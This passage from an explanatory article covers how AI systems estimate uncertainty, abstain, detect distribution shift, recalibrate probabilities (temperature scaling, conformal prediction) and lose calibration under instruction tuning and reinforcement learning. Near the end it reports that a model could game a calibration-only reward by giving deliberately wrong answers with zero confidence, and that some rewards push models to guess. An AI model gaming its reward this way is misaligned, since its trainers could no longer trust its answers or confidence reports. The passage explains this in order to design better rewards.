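If entropy is unreliable on inputs far from the training data, a system could measure that distance and abstain when it is large. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many abstention scores come from methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Saeed and colleagues measured how far the model's internal representation of each question lay from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. This distance was almost useless for predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

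Adding distance from the training data to a learned score made it miss its targets more often. Across targets of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the number of tests that missed rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Saeed and colleagues explain that inputs far from the training data can be easy, while the model gets some questions close to it wrong with high confidence. They also tried using distance only to decide which inputs should face a stricter threshold, but this had little effect.

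A simpler precaution worked better. The researchers set one threshold on the original data and another on two deliberately different tasks, then applied the stricter one to every input. At the 10 percent target, this reduced misses to 3 of 27 for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger. Coverage for the larger model fell from 60.1 to 52.7 percent. The researchers found this rule while analysing the results, so it still needs an independent test.

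Engineers can also train a network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident predictions on them and on the slight variations of them that drew the most confident predictions. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar. The method can't be expected to help when inputs shift in ways that look nothing like the noise.

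### Watching the stream

A shift in the data that can't be seen in any single case may be clear across fifty. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of healthy ones. If 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, the model should flag 18 percent of all patients, or 9 in every 50. Suppose it flags 21 of the latest 50 instead. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, then gives a value of 19.5. When the data are stable, a single test gives a value above 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

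If only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, the same numbers reveal the new rate. Write *π* for that rate:

$$0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.42$$

The solution is *π* = 0.4, the winter rate from the first example. The hospital can then multiply the model's odds by six without collecting new diagnoses, although an estimate from 50 patients is rough. The method fails if the images of sick or healthy patients have also changed, because the 90 and 10 percent rates no longer hold.

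In Saeed and colleagues' simulations, a test of this kind on windows of 50 predictions detected 95 to 99 percent of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence or distance missed. They set the alarm level so that at most 5 percent of unshifted streams would trigger it. But an alarm doesn't mean the system has become less accurate. The changes in these simulations didn't lower accuracy, partly because the data came from an easier task than average.

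Another approach is to adjust some of the model's parameters on the new inputs, still without labels, to lower the entropy of its predictions. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes this as the dominant objective for adapting image classifiers in use, and says it reliably reduces errors under mild shifts. However, it is prone to collapse, because a model that labels every scan clear with complete certainty has an entropy of zero. According to the paper, this happens when the shift merges groups of images that were distinct in the model's internal representation, which concentrates predictions in a few classes. The paper also warns that shifts in medical imaging are usually subtler than the artificial distortions in standard tests, and that methods tuned on those distortions don't transfer reliably.

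### New labels from the place of use

Measuring the error rate directly requires labelled cases from the new setting, but a modest number can reveal a large rise in errors. Suppose doctors in the two-scanner example check 100 randomly chosen answers. They would find 11 or more errors about 98 percent of the time at the actual error rate of 18 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time if the rate were still 5 percent. The check would also show that most of the errors come from the new scanner, with about 15 in its 29 or so answers and three or four in the other 71. The hospital could then send every image from the new scanner to a radiologist, which would return the error rate to 5 percent but reduce coverage to 56 percent.

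Engineers need more labels to show that a system is safe than to show that it is broken. To certify an error rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence, they need at least 45 answered cases with no errors, and more if there are errors. Saeed and colleagues had between 60 and 350 answered cases for each threshold, and could certify this error rate only when the observed rate was below about 2 to 3 percent. In most runs, no threshold based on the original data alone passed, so the system abstained on every case.

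They also retrained the models on several new kinds of data, one after another, and used labelled examples to certify new thresholds for a target error rate of 10 percent. On the original tasks, the larger model then answered 85.7 percent of the questions with an error rate of 4.7 percent. The smaller model answered 64.5 percent with an error rate of 11.6 percent, slightly over the target. Each figure comes from a single run, and a certificate with 90 percent confidence allows the error rate to exceed the target one time in ten.

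## What happens when the model's probabilities are wrong?

A model's probabilities can fail to match how often it is right, even when its inputs look just like its training data. For example, if a model choosing between two labels always gives its answer a probability of 0.95 but is right 70 percent of the time, the entropy computed from its probabilities is 0.29 bits, when 0.88 bits would be accurate. How much harm this does depends on whether the model is equally overconfident for all inputs.

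### Even and uneven overconfidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that multiplies the correct log-odds by about 3.5 turns 0.70 into 0.95, and distorts other probabilities as follows:

| Actual chance of being right | Stated probability | Accurate entropy, bits | Reported entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
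| 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.9995 | 0.47 | 0.006 |

The cases are still in the right order, so an abstention threshold based on error rates in held-out cases works as well as before, but a threshold stated as a probability does not. If an error is ten times as bad as abstaining, Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being correct is at least 0.9. The model would then answer the last three cases, although the true probability is that high only in the last one.

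Entropy can also rank predictions in the wrong order when a model is more overconfident on some inputs than on others. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its predictions on scans from one clinic and is right on 70 percent of them, but assigns 0.90 on scans from another and is right on 90 percent. The first clinic's scans have lower entropy and so rank as safer, although their error rate is three times as high. Any entropy threshold that accepts the second clinic's scans also accepts the first's. The same problem occurs with language models that are confidently wrong about some topics.

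### The log-loss check

The entropy of a model's predictions is the average log loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct, so engineers can compare the entropy with the log loss they measure on labelled cases. For the model that always assigns a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits, but the measured loss is 1.35 bits (a true entropy of 0.88 plus a divergence of 0.47). Entropy far below the measured log loss indicates overconfidence, and entropy far above it indicates underconfidence.

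With two outcomes, a stated probability *q* and an actual accuracy *p*, the gap has a simple form:

$$\text{log loss}-\text{reported entropy}=(q-p)\,\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a model's probabilities are right, its average log loss should match its average entropy, so a gap between the two shows that the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to one of two outcomes in every case, but that outcome occurs only 70% of the time. The gap is the error in probability multiplied by the log odds the model assigned, log2(0.95/0.05), which gives 0.25 × 4.25, or 1.06 bits. Because log odds grow with confidence, the same error produces a larger gap when the model is more confident. The check can miss problems because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others.

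### Counting the same evidence twice

Wrong probabilities also distort a model's estimate of how much an observation will reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a system gives a diagnosis a 50 percent probability and plans to take two readings, each right 90 percent of the time, whose errors it assumes are independent. Under that assumption, the readings will agree 82 percent of the time, leaving 0.095 bits of entropy, and disagree 18 percent of the time, leaving 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 0.26 bits. But if the second device only copies the first, the second reading adds no information, and the correct expected entropy is 0.47 bits.

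The mistake doesn't show up in the system's entropy. Because the readings always agree, the system always assigns a probability of 0.988, and its entropy is 0.095 bits, even lower than its model predicts. Yet it is right only 90 percent of the time, and its log loss is 0.65 bits. Ignoring the second reading would have lowered the log loss to 0.47 bits. The constant agreement is a clue, since 20 independent pairs would all agree only about 2 percent of the time.

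The mistake can also make the system choose the wrong action. Suppose the second reading could instead come from an independent device that is right 80 percent of the time, which would leave 0.36 bits of uncertainty on average. The system chooses the copy because it wrongly calculates that the copy would leave only 0.26 bits.

### Experiments chosen by a wrong model

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* explains that expected information gain is especially sensitive to errors in the model because it uses the model twice, to simulate the results and to update on them. It can therefore give high scores to experiments that would be informative only if the model were right.

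A model that selects its own data can also preserve its errors. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that if the model is wrong, its predictions can depend on how it chose the data, even after unlimited observations. For example, a model might assume that *y* is a straight-line function of *x* between −1 and 1 when actually *y* = *x*². Measurements at the two ends are the most informative about a straight line, so the model measures only there. Both ends give a value of 1, so it becomes increasingly certain that *y* is 1 everywhere. Its mean squared error over the whole range is 0.53. With randomly placed measurements, it would settle on a flat line at one third, with an error of 0.09, and the measurements in the middle would show that the relationship is curved.

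One remedy is to penalise experiments whose inputs differ too much from a reference set of test inputs, but this works only if such a set is available. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* attributes this remedy to Tang and colleagues (2025).

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* itself treats the problem as a game. The experimenter picks an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst process for generating the data, within a set distance of the model. The solution is to choose experiments by a more cautious measure of information, and to give the data less weight when updating beliefs about the unknown *θ*:

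$$p(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Setting *α* to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and as *α* approaches 0 the data lose all influence. For the two copied readings, an *α* of 0.5 happens to be right. Each reading then multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, so the two together give a probability of 0.9. If the readings were independent and agreed, the correct probability would be 0.988, so 0.9 would be too low.

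The method's tests included two simulated problems with 10,000 experiments each. In one, the model fitted a straight line but underestimated how often extreme measurements occur. In the other, it divided 100 people between two groups to estimate a rate for each, but underestimated how much the results vary. The typical errors (root mean squared) were:

| Problem | Updating | Random experiments | Optimised experiments |
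|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Bayes' rule | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| | *α* = 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Two groups | Bayes' rule | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| | *α* = 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

With two groups, optimising the standard information gain was barely better than choosing at random, and the robust method cut the error by a third. For the straight line, the robust method improved on the standard one by only 4 percent. These results use the values of *α* that worked best in hindsight. How to set *α* as data accumulate is still an open problem.

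In the two-group simulation, at the settings with the lowest error, the robust method put all 100 people in the same group, while the standard method split them 41 to 59. The robust method's estimate for the empty group came entirely from the model's starting assumptions, which were correct in this simulation but might not be in a real trial.

Other proposals protect against different errors. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) ranks experiments by their information gain under the worst small change to the starting beliefs. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) updates beliefs with a loss function instead of the model's probability for the data. It reports results similar to the standard method's when the model is right, and usually better when the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal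 Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) includes a score for how well an experiment could detect that the model is wrong. Such a score could favour measuring the middle of the curve in the example above.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had a calibration error of 4.9 percent, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 percent.

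Guo and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence starts from the training loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its log loss on them by raising its confidence. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss on the same images rose. Calibration also tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers don't claim that these factors cause the overconfidence.

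"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" recommended temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by the constant *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled cases. For the model that always states 0.95, *T* is about 3.5, which lowers the stated probability to 0.70 and raises the entropy to 0.88 bits. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A more flexible adjustment with about 10,000 parameters raised the error to 25.5 percent because it overfitted the held-out cases.

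Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show how this relates to the log-loss check. If *β* is 1/*T* and *𝓛* is the average log loss on the held-out cases, then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\text{average log loss}-\text{average reported entropy}\big)$$

At the best temperature the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal and the model passes the check on the held-out cases. But if the model made no errors on those cases, the best temperature is zero, and every future prediction becomes completely certain. This can happen just because there were too few held-out cases. To prevent it, Mattei and Loureiro suggest never letting the adjustment increase a model's confidence.

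### What later training does to language models

A language model first learns to predict text by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models at this stage, called base models, are very well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. If 70 percent of a base model's sampled answers to a question share the same meaning, that answer is right about 70 percent of the time. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, as did reasoning step by step before answering.

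Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If the model instead earns a point for each correct answer, it should always say A, which earns 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.58 for saying A 70 percent of the time and B the rest. The model's entropy then falls to zero, but its error rate is still 30 percent. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such rewards also encourage models to guess when uncertain.

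Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) writes this penalty as *β* times the divergence from that model. The penalty limits the effect but may not prevent it. With the same rewards, a starting probability of 0.7 for A and a *β* of 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and has an entropy of 0.07 bits.

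Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this makes models overconfident because DPO fits the probability of a preference, not the probability of an output. Suppose people prefer A to B in 70 percent of comparisons. With a *β* of 0.1, DPO fits this rate by multiplying the model's odds of A over B by about 4,800. A model that started at even odds would then choose A with a probability of 0.9998. It would have learned the preference rate correctly, but its outputs would have almost no entropy.

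*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single training run in which a search agent's average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning, as the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same collapse in models rewarded for answers that a program can verify, and finds that calibration is worse when the collapse is more severe. It traces the collapse mainly to the tokens that training reinforces because they led to better results than expected. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that the drift in calibration can turn abstentions into confident answers, so a model may seem more capable when it has only become more willing to guess.

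*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applied the log-loss check to long texts, comparing the entropy of texts that models wrote with the models' log loss on human texts. The models had 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, and the texts were encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. The base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer, because the models had to continue from their own earlier mistakes. Larger models did only slightly better on articles and stories, and moderately better on programs.

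Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions and raised their log loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. However, these measurements compare the models with human text, which tuned assistants are no longer trained to imitate. The higher log loss therefore shows that they assign less probability to what people write, not necessarily that their answers are wrong more often.

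Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy but raises log loss. Because language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, lowering it can even increase entropy, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a small example. In another example, a model says "no" and stops with probability 0.4, or says "yes" with probability 0.6 and adds one of eight equally likely explanations. The entropy of its answers is 2.77 bits. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "yes" to 0.69, and the entropy rises to 2.97 bits because more answers include an explanation.

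Cao and colleagues prove that a model could correct its entropy without raising its log loss if it could predict future entropy. Their method adjusts the probability of each possible next token *y*:

$$p'(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{1+a}\,e^{-a\,H(y)}$$

*H*(*y*) is the entropy, in nats, of the rest of the text if the model chooses *y*. A positive *a* makes the model avoid tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations. The method is impractical, since it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

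A more practical approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that a model can exploit a reward for calibration alone. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. If the model gives an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right and states 70 percent confidence, its expected penalty is 0.21, but if it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states zero confidence, it has no penalty. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest answer then earns 0.49 on average and the deliberately wrong one earns zero.

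Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They separate the two objectives and report the best calibration among the methods they compared, with accuracy on par with ordinary reinforcement learning. But rewarding a model for stating well-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily restore the entropy of its outputs. For example, a model that always answers A to a question and correctly states 70 percent confidence still has zero entropy across its sampled answers.

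### What an average guarantee leaves out

Recalibration matches stated probabilities to observed frequencies, but only on average over cases like those in the held-out data. Suppose a model always states 0.95 for two equally large groups of patients, and is right for 95 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other. Temperature scaling changes every stated probability to 0.70. The reported entropy and the average log loss are then both 0.88 bits, so comparing them reveals no error. Accurate entropies would be 0.29 bits for the first group and 0.99 bits for the second.

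*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. For each held-out case, calculate one minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

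If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90 percent of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee can fail if the inputs change after deployment.

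The 90 percent guarantee applies to all the prediction sets together and may not hold for those with only one label. Suppose 1,000 patients with two possible diagnoses produce 600 sets with one label and 400 with both. The sets with both labels always contain the correct diagnosis, so all 100 permitted errors can occur in the 600 single-label sets. A system that answers only when the set has one label could then be wrong about 17 percent of the time.

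The sets can miss the true label much more often for a small group than for patients overall. If they contain the true label for 95 percent of a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, and for only 45 percent of the rest, the overall rate is still 90 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample could give sets that miss the true label in nearly all future cases.

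*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that researchers have proved no method can guarantee the target for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Engineers can guarantee it for groups they name in advance by running the procedure separately on each group, using held-out cases from that group. If the target is 90 percent and a group has fewer than nine held-out cases, the procedure can guarantee the target only by including every label in the set. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that gives exact guarantees for any finite collection of groups at once.

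*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) measured the problem in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, where the method returns a range of values instead of a set of labels. One standard version fell short of its target in 44 percent of the high-risk subgroups. Calibrating for the subgroups largely corrected this, but required wider ranges for rare clinical groups. The paper's own method reached the same rates as the 2023 method, with ranges up to about 35 percent narrower for those groups. Both methods protect only the subgroups that someone has specified.
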